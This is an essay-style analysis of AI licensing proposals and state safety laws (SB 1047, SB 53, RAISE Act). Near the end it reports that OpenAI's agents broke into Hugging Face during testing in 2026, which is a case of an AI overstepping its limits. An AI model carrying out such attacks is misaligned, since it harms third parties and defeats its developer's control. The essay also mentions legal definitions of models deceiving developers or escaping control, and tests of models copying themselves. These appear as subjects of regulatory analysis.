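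Whether a licence protects a company from lawsuits depends on how legislators write the law, and the United States has examples of both outcomes. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of a high-risk medical device blocks many suits under state law over its safety. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a patient sue over a drug whose label the FDA had approved. Hawley had asked at the hearing why Congress should not simply let people sue AI companies, and the framework he wrote with Blumenthal included both a licence and a right to sue, which met West's objection on paper. Altman's three-point answer didn't mention liability, although he had told Graham that companies should bear clear responsibility.

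The two criticisms partly conflict, because a licence that any company can get by ticking boxes does little to keep out competitors unless the paperwork is expensive. Both could be true of a badly designed licence, with paperwork heavy enough to deter newcomers but too shallow to catch a dangerous model.

### Which came first

All of these proposals predate Anthropic's policy, the first company framework, so the frameworks cannot have caused them. The latest, Blumenthal and Hawley's plan, came out less than two weeks before the policy took effect. Even the White House's voluntary commitments came two months after Altman's testimony. Blumenthal commended the administration for them at a hearing on 25 July, the Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023).

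The safety frameworks and the licensing proposals resemble each other partly because a few people who were working out how to test for dangerous abilities supplied ideas to both. In his written testimony, Altman said that the Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4's ability to carry out certain actions autonomously before its release. The part of that centre that became METR then advised Anthropic on its policy. Both that policy and Altman's answer to Kennedy included tests of whether a model could copy itself.

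Could the frameworks have served the proposal afterwards? In principle they could. A licensing agency needs a list of dangerous abilities, tests for them and a standard to pass, and Altman had little of this ready in May. He told Ossoff that he would rather follow up than name abilities off the cuff. OpenAI's framework later named them, with thresholds and the safeguards that each one triggers, and an official who wanted to write the licensing rules could have started from it. (Biological weapons are in the current version. Persuasion, Altman's other example, is not.)

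The Senate held nine closed "insight forums" about AI in the autumn of 2023. In May 2024 the organisers passed the subject to the committees with a list of suggested topics such as worker training, energy use and election disinformation, as Fortune (2024) reported. AI Now's directors called the forums "a stalling tactic". The forums did not lead to a licensing agency that could have used the frameworks, and OpenAI was not publicly using its own framework to argue for one.

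### From licence to "disastrous"

In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have made safety protocols a legal duty, and argued that the federal government, not individual states, should make the rules for frontier models. This was compatible with Altman's request to the Senate for a national agency, although OpenAI was now opposing a bill about safety protocols after having called for licences.

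On 8 May 2025 Altman testified in the Senate again, at a Commerce Committee hearing on winning the AI race with China. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the European Union and create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025).

Altman had reversed his position, even though Cruz's question was loaded and few witnesses would defend heavy-handed regulation. He had proposed to Kennedy that a model pass an agency's tests before release, which is a form of prior approval. He also objected to the delay caused by the European approach, telling another senator that OpenAI often had to launch products without Europe because of the long process there before a model could be released. Any licence causes such delay, including the one he had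 proposed.

When Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no and that some policy was good. But he added that he had become more afraid of it going too far as he had "learned more about how the world works." When Maria Cantwell of Washington asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set standards for AI, the other three witnesses said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

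Microsoft also changed its position. Its president, Brad Smith, had presented the licensing blueprint two years earlier, but he told Cruz that the country should be very careful to avoid "these pre-approval requirements" because they would slow innovation.

Altman's change of position is hard to reconcile with the view that licensing was a long-term plan to keep rivals out. Protection from competitors would have been worth more to OpenAI in 2025, when it had over 500 million weekly users and more competitors, than in 2023. Perhaps Altman meant what he said both times and had changed his mind. Or he may have been telling each committee what it wanted to hear. In 2023 several senators were keen on a new agency, and in 2025 the chairman had just praised President Trump for reversing his predecessor's AI policy. Either way, OpenAI was not working steadily towards a licence in the two years after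 it published its framework.

### Mandatory tests without a veto

In June 2026 OpenAI moved partway back toward Altman's 2023 proposal. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal law built around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already tested models for companies that volunteered. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine what a model could do and how well its safeguards worked, and then recommend changes.

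OpenAI wrote that CAISI's role was "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded to them. The law would set a deadline for CAISI. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Dunmore, the imaginary company whose model helps a student make a nerve agent, would have to hand the model over in good time. CAISI might report that the filters fail too often. Dunmore would have to publish that finding, but could still release the model on Monday. Because of the deadline, the model could also be released if the government did nothing, whereas under a licence official delay would block it. This is not a licence by the definition used for the other cases, though it requires much more than transparency. Developers would also have to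 protect unreleased model weights, put safeguards in place against severe risks and pay for an independent audit every year.

OpenAI's later proposal for a federal law keeps the outside audits and the testing for dangerous abilities from Altman's three points for Kennedy, but models would no longer have to pass the tests. The agency would no longer issue licences. Developers would, however, have to publish their safety frameworks, and annual auditors would check whether they follow them. OpenAI also wanted the law to override state laws on the same risks.

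Critics disagreed about whether the missing veto was a flaw. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, said the requirement binds only as far as CAISI can keep pace with every new release, so underfunding the office would make the requirement nearly meaningless. Blumenthal had similarly warned in 2023 that Congress could create ten new agencies and companies would still outmaneuver them if the agencies lacked enough money and scientific expertise. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, worried more about a testing office that grew too strong. Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes Ball approving of giving the work to a civilian office that mostly avoids classified methods, because that would keep it from becoming a licensing regime. Ball thought the White House's voluntary review of new models, which had a classified process,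 might become a permit system in practice.

Ball worries that policy could drift into licensing, and OpenAI's plan supports that worry more than anything the company had proposed since 2023. If Congress adopted the plan, the government would have a permanent testing office, a legal duty for companies to submit models to it and a waiting period before release. A later Congress could turn it into a licensing office with a short amendment that removed the deadline and let CAISI block releases. OpenAI wrote that CAISI should be able to take on new responsibilities as risks became clearer. However, a Congress that wanted licences could also write them from scratch, and opponents could quote OpenAI's explicit rejection of a veto.

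By September, after the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's Critical rating, OpenAI's tone was more urgent. On 9 September Lehane (2026), its chief global affairs officer, set out the company's position in *The AI policy window is open*. He called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, and urged Congress to pass them before it adjourned. He said the rules should apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and leave start-ups alone. He also endorsed four Californian bills, saying OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them but had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

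In one passage, Lehane went further than the June plan. He wanted governments to establish "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop", and said that if developers could not meet certain bars without slowing down, safety should come first. He didn't say who would decide whether a company had met them. If the company decides, the bars are a safety framework with a common standard. If an official can order a halt when a company falls short, the government has the power to stop development. If a company must show an official that it has met the bars before it starts its next training run, it needs a licence for training, close to what Altman described to Hawley in 2023. Lehane referred readers to the June plan for the details of a federal law, and that plan lets the developer decide whether to release a model.

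## SB 1047, which would have made safety protocols a legal duty

On 7 February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill to make the developers of the largest AI models write safety protocols and follow them. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first safety frameworks only months before. The legislature amended the bill over the next six months and passed it at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

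Wiener openly based the bill on companies' voluntary commitments. When he introduced it, his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* mentioned that several large Californian developers had made voluntary commitments on cybersecurity and safety testing, and argued that the state should require basic precautions in line with the industry's best practice. After the final vote, he said the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made", according to his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. That statement clearly supports the view that lawmakers copy company promises into law. But no AI company sponsored the bill. Its sponsors were three advocacy groups: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

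### Which models and which harms

As passed by the California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetical operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible for the altered copy. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which rose only with inflation, so the agency could not have extended the law to a model that cost less than $100 million to train.

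The 10^26 figure matches one in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, as the law firm Covington's blog Inside Global Tech pointed out. The legislature did not take its thresholds from company frameworks, which base theirs on what a model can do. The February version had no dollar minimum and also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As training became cheaper, that rule would have reached smaller and smaller developers.

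The bill defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The same casualties or damage counted if a model caused them while acting with little human supervision, through conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other grave harms of comparable severity counted too. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had in mind damage several hundred times greater than $500 million.

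The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it, and information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. If the chemistry student had learned from Dunmore's model only what was in a public library, the bill would not have held Dunmore responsible for the nerve agent.

### The protocol beside a company framework

SB 1047 would have required a developer to write and implement a "safety and security protocol" before training began. The protocol had to describe protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care, and state its requirements precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had met them. It also had to identify tests for an unreasonable risk of critical harm and explain how those tests accounted for people later modifying the model or using it to build another dangerous one. The developer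 would have had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, publish the protocol with redactions, and send a copy to the state attorney general, who could demand the full text.

| | A company framework | SB 1047 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | The company picks the abilities it treats as dangerous | The statute defines critical harm |
| Tests | The company picks them | The company picks them, but must keep enough detail for outsiders to repeat them |
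| Model weights | The company sets its own level of security | The company must take reasonable precautions, including against well-resourced hackers |
| Stopping | Some companies name the conditions | Every developer names the conditions and must be able to carry out a shutdown |
| Amendments | The company can rewrite the document at any time | The company can rewrite it, but must publish important changes within 30 days |
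| Outside check | The company decides whether to have one | An auditor reports every year from 2026 |
| A dangerous model | The company decides whether to release it | Release is unlawful if it carries an unreasonable risk of critical harm |

The legislature copied the basic structure of the frameworks: tests for dangerous abilities, security for the weights, conditions for stopping, and a written procedure for changing the rules. It let developers choose their own tests, as the frameworks do. The Assembly's privacy committee said in June that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement".

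The bill would have introduced a new requirement that developers be able to halt training and shut down every copy of a model that they controlled. The February text covered copies in the possession of "a person" without saying which person, and critics feared that it would force developers to put a kill switch into models that anyone could download. The legislature later limited the duty to copies the developer controlled.

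The annual audit was also new. From 2026, an outside auditor would have listed any breaches and assessed the company's internal controls. The company would have published a redacted report, but a bad report would not have blocked anything.

SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk had a partial precedent in Anthropic's 2023 promise to delay a release when its safeguards fell short. Anthropic judged for itself whether they did, whereas under SB 1047 a court could have overruled the developer's judgement. The ban would also have covered the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

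Other duties had little to do with the frameworks. Developers had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and could not punish employees who reported violations. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters had to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, keep records, and be able to shut down that customer's work. Microsoft had proposed a year earlier that the government license such data centres, but SB 1047 did not require them to have a licence.

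The bill would have given company frameworks more legal force by making them part of the test for whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Courts would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models. If the leading developers had improved their frameworks, the legal standard would have risen without another vote. It could also have fallen. In 2026, for instance, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, a rival could have cited that in its own defence.

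### Certifying a model before training it

The version introduced in February, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), instead required developers to consider, before training a model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, or come close to having one, even after outside experts had retrained it to bring that capability out. Developers who could do this had to send a certificate to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, explaining their reasons under penalty of perjury. They could then go ahead with few further duties.

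A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but it first had to secure the weights, build a means of shutdown, write a protocol and give the Division a copy. It had to hold off on training if an unreasonable risk remained. After training, it had to test the model, and could certify it then if the results were good enough. Otherwise, it could release the model with safeguards unless the risk was still unreasonable, and it had to certify its compliance with the law every year.

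The certificate therefore exempted a developer from the heavier duties, and no developer needed one to train a model. In the spring, an amended text, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), made this clearer by replacing the term with "limited duty exemption". A developer could qualify by showing that its model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that had already qualified, or than a smaller model that was obviously harmless. This could help a company some way behind the leaders but not one training the best model in the world, so this part of the bill would not have protected the leaders from competition.

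### Whether the certificate worked like a permit

Critics can still make a good case that the February version would have worked like a permit, whatever its text required. It required an executive to sign a certificate about a model before training, when nobody could test it. The certificate had to cover what the model could do after experts had tampered with it, and signing a false one would have been a crime. A careful executive would have asked the Frontier Model Division beforehand what it would accept, and waited for the answer. The same office would have collected the certificates, charged a fee for them, written guidance for developers and advised the attorney general on possible violations. Few companies would have started a $100 million training run after that office had informally objected.

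The bill's rules on guidance made this case stronger. A developer without a safety determination had to implement all "covered guidance", which included guidance from the Division and the federal government as well as industry best practice. Best practice included the precautions taken by developers of comparable models, so if Anthropic had adopted a new test, OpenAI might have had to adopt it too. The Division could also add to the list of what a protocol had to contain. With those powers, it could have set a condition that no developer could meet, and so stopped training in California without refusing an application.

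The defenders' main reply was that no official had to approve anything. The certificate took effect when the developer sent it, so the training was lawful even if nobody at the Division ever read it. The threat of perjury was also narrower than it sounds, because perjury means swearing to something you know is false. By March, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a developer that got the determination wrong in good faith would still count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the other requirements.

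Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, answered complaints that its standards were vague in his *Guide to SB 1047*. He argued that a developer can know in advance that it is complying only if the government evaluates the model and says so, which is prior restraint. Because the bill did not require permission, developers had to live with some uncertainty. This argument is persuasive against critics who wanted clear rules without licences, but less so against those who also opposed the duty.

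The February version would not have created a licensing system under the definition used for the other cases, because developers would not have needed permission to train or release a model. But it would have let the Division write binding rules, and a later legislature could have built a licensing system on that power fairly easily.

### The auditor's certificate of June

The bill was closest to a licensing scheme midway through its passage. The February version told the Division to accredit private bodies that could certify developers' compliance with the Division's standards, but developers did not have to use them. In June, amendments in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed making certification compulsory from 1 January 2028. A developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using a covered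 model or making it available to the public.

The same document said that the bill did not create "a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". That was true of the years before 2028. From then on, Dunmore would have needed a private auditor's signature to release its model. This still fell short of a licence from a public authority, but the state would have decided which firms could sign. If it had accredited only a few, or threatened to drop those it thought too lenient, it would have had a good deal of control over releases.

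The committee also simplified the bill by removing the limited duty exemption, so that every covered developer would have the same duties. It described the result as the "bare minimum" that Californians should expect.

### What changed in August

The Appropriations Committee then removed most of what had made the bill look like a permit system. According to Mowshowitz's list of the changes, the committee cut the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause. Developers would report to the attorney general instead of the division, and the annual report replaced the auditor's certificate.

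A nine-member Board of Frontier Models remained, with seats for the open-source community, the AI industry, and experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. It would have approved regulations on the computing thresholds and on how auditors worked, as well as guidance on preventing critical harm, which developers only had to "consider." Mowshowitz reports that the economist Tyler Cowen and Dean Ball had warned that a new regulator would look for more things to regulate. The board gave less reason for that concern, since it had no staff of inspectors to expand and no power over particular models.

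The committee also changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The old standard required a protocol to give reasonable assurance that following it would prevent critical harm. Reasonable care is the ordinary test for negligence in American law, which compares what someone did with what a sensible person would have done in the same position. If Dunmore's filters failed and people died, the question under the old wording would have been whether its protocol had given good enough grounds for expecting the filters to hold. Under the new wording, it would be whether a careful developer, knowing what Dunmore knew, would have released the model with those filters. A company that took sensible precautions and was unlucky would therefore have a better defence.

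The February version of the bill required the attorney general to sue on reasonable cause to believe that someone was breaking the law. It allowed fines of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones, even if nobody had been harmed. The final version let the attorney general choose whether to sue. It limited fines to violations that hurt someone, damaged property or led to its theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, and it based the percentages on the cost of computing alone. If a model cost $200 million in computing power, the state could have fined a first offender at most $20 million, although it could also have sought damages.

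Before any harm occurred, the attorney general could still have asked a judge for an injunction, an order to fix the violation or to stop. Mowshowitz thought an injunction would be hard to get, but the state could have halted a release if it had persuaded a court that the risk was unreasonable.

The final version did not require a licence either. The developer would have had to send the attorney general its protocol before training and a signed statement of compliance within 30 days after release, but neither training nor release had to wait for the attorney general to review them. Mowshowitz wrote that "at heart, the bill is a transparency bill", and called it the best light-touch bill anyone was likely to get. He was right that most of the work would have gone into transparency, but the bill also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Dunmore would have broken the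 law by releasing such a model even if it had published everything on time, including the nerve-agent result. Every version of SB 1047 went beyond transparency by imposing a duty of care that a court could enforce before anyone got hurt.

### Who supported it and who opposed it

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the industry's trade associations opposed the bill. According to Kohler (2024) in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, they argued that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than model development. OpenAI added that weapons of mass destruction were a federal matter. Meta releases the weights of many of its models so that anyone can download and adapt them. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told lawmakers that the bill would endanger open-source models that start-ups rely on. He also wrote that it would "rely on standards that do not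 exist", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

The venture capital firm a16z also campaigned against the bill. Mowshowitz accused a16z and Meta of leading a dishonest campaign that attributed to the bill provisions it had never contained or that the legislature had already removed. He is partisan, but some of the opponents' claims he lists were plainly wrong, such as the claim that a state agency could lower the $100 million threshold.

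The investors' one sound argument was that SB 1047 could have hurt start-ups indirectly, even though it placed no duties on those that trained small models. If Meta had decided that it could not release a powerful model's weights without unreasonable risk, every start-up that hoped to build on them would have lost out. Mowshowitz admitted this but replied that such a release would be negligent and should not happen. The two sides disagreed more about the danger of open models than about the wording of the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had a related worry that developers would be reluctant to build on a model that its owner had to be able to switch off. Kohler notes that she was reportedly starting an AI company at the time.

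Anthropic offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it. Mowshowitz credits the company with many of the August changes and says it asked for the removal of the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic then gave what Kohler calls measured support, arguing that serious misuse might be only one to three years away and that neither the market nor Congress was likely to deal with it in time. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also supported the bill. Some people who wanted a strong law thought the August amendments had weakened SB 1047.

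The history of SB 1047 fits poorly with the claim that large developers want their own practices made law to burden their rivals. The bill would have put those practices into law and applied only to companies that could spend $100 million on a training run, yet most of the companies it covered fought it. A critic could reasonably call Anthropic's influence on the bill regulatory capture, but the company used that influence to remove the state office that most resembled a licensing authority, which a company seeking licensing would have tried to keep.

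Lawmakers moved towards a permit in June and away from it in August, under pressure from the industry and its critics, so there was no steady progression from frameworks to permits. A legislature that wanted to go further could still start from the June clause on auditors, because the committee had already drafted it.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objected mainly to the bill's choice of models. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing,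 and flexible enough to keep up with it.

Newsom's veto message did not object to licensing, whether as permits, prior approval or the certificates in earlier versions of the bill. He mentioned the Board of Frontier Models when he described the bill, but did not object to it. He accepted Wiener's main premise, that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He also acknowledged that California might need to act alone if Congress did not act.

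Newsom's veto message gives only the reasons he chose to publish, and he had heard from powerful opponents, including Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House of Representatives. But licensing does not appear in Kohler's account of the opponents' arguments either. Their arguments concerned innovation, open models, immature science and the role of the federal government.

A bill that met Newsom's objections might well have regulated more companies, because it would have had to cover smaller models and particular uses of AI. It would have looked more like the "precision regulation" IBM had recommended to the US Senate. Newsom did not ask the legislature for such a bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that on the day of the veto he announced he had enlisted leading AI experts to advise the state. Their work led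 to SB 53, a narrower law on frontier models that he signed a year later.

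## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law on frontier models that Wiener had also written. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. That December, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) on the understanding that the legislature would soon replace its text with something closer to California's. The replacement also requires large developers to register with the state before they operate there. This requirement resembles a licence more than anything else in either law.

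### Company commitments in the statute

After the veto, Newsom set up the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised SB 1047, Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their final report, in June 2025, endorsed no bill but recommended an approach they called "trust, but verify". SB 53 had begun as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, which the state senate passed by 37 votes to 0. Wiener then added duties based on the report, and the senate approved the final text by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

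While SB 53 awaited Newsom's decision, Senator Scott Wiener's office noted in *What They Are Saying* that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily committed to safety testing and written protocols. It then said that "SB 53 codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". This statement directly supports the argument that company promises turn into law.

The legislature made the same point in the statute. In its opening findings, which explain the law but impose no duties, it wrote that the major developers have already made publishing a framework "an industry best practice", but that not all of them report consistently enough to protect the public. The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The bill's vocabulary moved closer to the companies' as it advanced. The July draft still used SB 1047's term, "safety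 and security protocol", but by September the bill required a "frontier AI framework".

### What developers have to do

SB 53 defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

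A frontier developer below the revenue line must publish only a few details when it releases a new model: the release date, the model's languages and intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. It must also report serious incidents.

Most of the duties fall on the large developers. Each must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. They include:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
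- the precautions it takes when a model crosses one
- how it weighs the test results when it decides on a release
- its use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased weights
- the dangers of using its own models internally

It must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with a justification, within 30 days.

With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can include this information in a system card, the document that leading developers already publish alongside a model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use of its models.

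SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

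The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. A developer may not stop them from telling the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law, or punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

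Only the attorney general can sue over the publishing and reporting duties, for up to $1 million per violation.

### What the legislature left out

SB 53 does not ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk. It also omits SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement, checks on computing customers and Board of Frontier Models. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care remains only in the findings, where the legislature writes that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

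The bill shrank further during its last summer and lost most of its verification provisions. In July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed annual outside audits from 2030 and a duty to disclose whether a company could shut down its models. Neither is in the final law. In September the same committee listed the changes that lawmakers had made to answer opponents. They had raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and replaced the attorney general's power to redefine who the law covers with a requirement that the Department of Technology send recommendations to the legislature.

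The remaining text "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess, reduce and manage catastrophic risks. None of the ten subjects is a condition for halting a release or a training run, so a developer could publish a framework that never mentions halting and still comply. Most of the company frameworks that METR examined at the end of 2025 did include such conditions. The legislature copied the parts of the frameworks that describe risks and precautions but left out the halting conditions, which most resemble a permit.

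If Dunmore's revenue puts it in the upper tier, it can publish a summary saying that its model helps a chemistry student make a nerve agent and that its filters sometimes fail, then release the model the same morning. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to read the summary before the release.

Large developers readily accepted SB 53. Anthropic supported the bill, and Jack Clark said it brought "real accountability". OpenAI and Meta, which had fought SB 1047, were mildly positive, as Jacobs reported in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*. The investment firm a16z acknowledged that the law made sensible allowances for start-ups but warned that it could still concentrate the market in the largest companies. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that developers would spend time and money on hypothetical risks,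 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025).

a16z's warning fits the theory that big companies want their own habits made into law, and so does the phrase "level playing field". But the costly duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the rivals who bear the cost are other giants. A start-up that trained a model above the threshold would have to fill in what amounts to a product label. The warning would be stronger if the legislature later lowered the revenue line, and the findings do say that smaller developers may need additional legislation one day.

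### Fines for breaking one's own framework

SB 53 goes beyond disclosure in one respect. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't. This makes it illegal for a large developer to violate its own framework. Before 2026, a company that ignored its safety policy risked embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit for misleading people.

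Suppose Dunmore promises in its framework not to release a model that helps with nerve agents until its filters stop 99 of every 100 test requests. The filters stop 90, and Dunmore releases the model anyway. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million even if Dunmore published the figure of 90 and nobody got hurt.

Dunmore can easily avoid this, though. It can rewrite the framework on Saturday to require 90, release the model on Monday, and publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't require advance notice or anyone's consent. But Dunmore can't keep the change secret, and the law also forbids materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk or follows its framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

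### Whether the law rewards modest promises

SB 53 punishes companies for breaking their promises but sets no minimum for what they must promise, which gives them a reason to promise less. A court can easily test a promise to "stop 99 of every 100 requests", but a promise to "apply mitigations that we judge appropriate" is nearly impossible to breach. A company's lawyers will prefer the vaguer promise, which satisfies SB 53 about as well.

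SB 1047 would have let courts compare developers' protocols, so a company that wrote a weak one would have hurt its own defence. SB 53 holds each company only to its own framework.

The fine is probably too small to matter much on its own. For the smallest company in the upper tier, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for OpenAI or Anthropic it is a negligible share. A public lawsuit in which the state obtains internal emails about the safety tests would worry a company more. Companies also face pressure not to weaken their frameworks, because customers, employees and journalists read them and a company that weakens one has to explain itself in writing.

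SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and weeks later Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the biggest change to any framework. Although the timing fits the theory that the law prompted the change, Anthropic would very likely have made it anyway. The problems it blamed, such as less careful competitors, were real and older than SB 53, and a $1 million fine would have added little to them.

The form of Anthropic's new policy is more suggestive. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations to the industry, which a lawyer worried about SB 53 would want because a company can't breach a recommendation. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 could serve a similar purpose. If only that document is OpenAI's framework under the law, the stricter promises in its Preparedness Framework stay voluntary. But the statute's definition covers any documented protocols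 for managing catastrophic risk, so the attorney general could argue that it includes the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI may also have only wanted one document that satisfies both California and the EU.

Some of the evidence points the other way. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A company trying to minimise its legal commitments would not normally ask for more, although OpenAI had just had a very public accident and needed to look responsible. Less than a year of changes at two companies is too little evidence to settle the matter. The incentive exists on paper, but so far it seems to have affected the arrangement of companies' promises more than their content.

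### The first serious incident, and the state's response

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and SB 53's reporting rule probably didn't cover the break-in. Under the final text, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2025 draft also counted damage to "rights in money or property", which might well have included a break-in at another company. Lawmakers narrowed the definition that September, one of the changes they made for opponents. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke deception and only if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

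Nobody outside the government can check whether companies have filed any incident reports. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will not publish its first anonymised summary before January 2027.

In September, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation into the break-in, and he then served a subpoena on OpenAI. In his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he said that companies whose models carry out cyberattacks, even during testing, "can and should be held legally accountable". He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The company had not answered his office's detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

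The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws, not SB 53. One forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and a breach of SB 53 could still count as an unlawful practice under it. The other deals with public nuisances, meaning conduct that endangers a whole community. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and made deceptive assurances about safety. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up the profits from them. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it had published detailed reports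 and strengthened its safeguards.

The most forceful action any state has taken against a frontier developer therefore rests mainly on laws that long predate safety frameworks. Under those laws, Bonta can seek a court order about how OpenAI develops models, while under SB 53 he can seek a fine. Voluntary promises also matter here, as evidence that the company misled people, so companies would have a reason to promise less even without SB 53.

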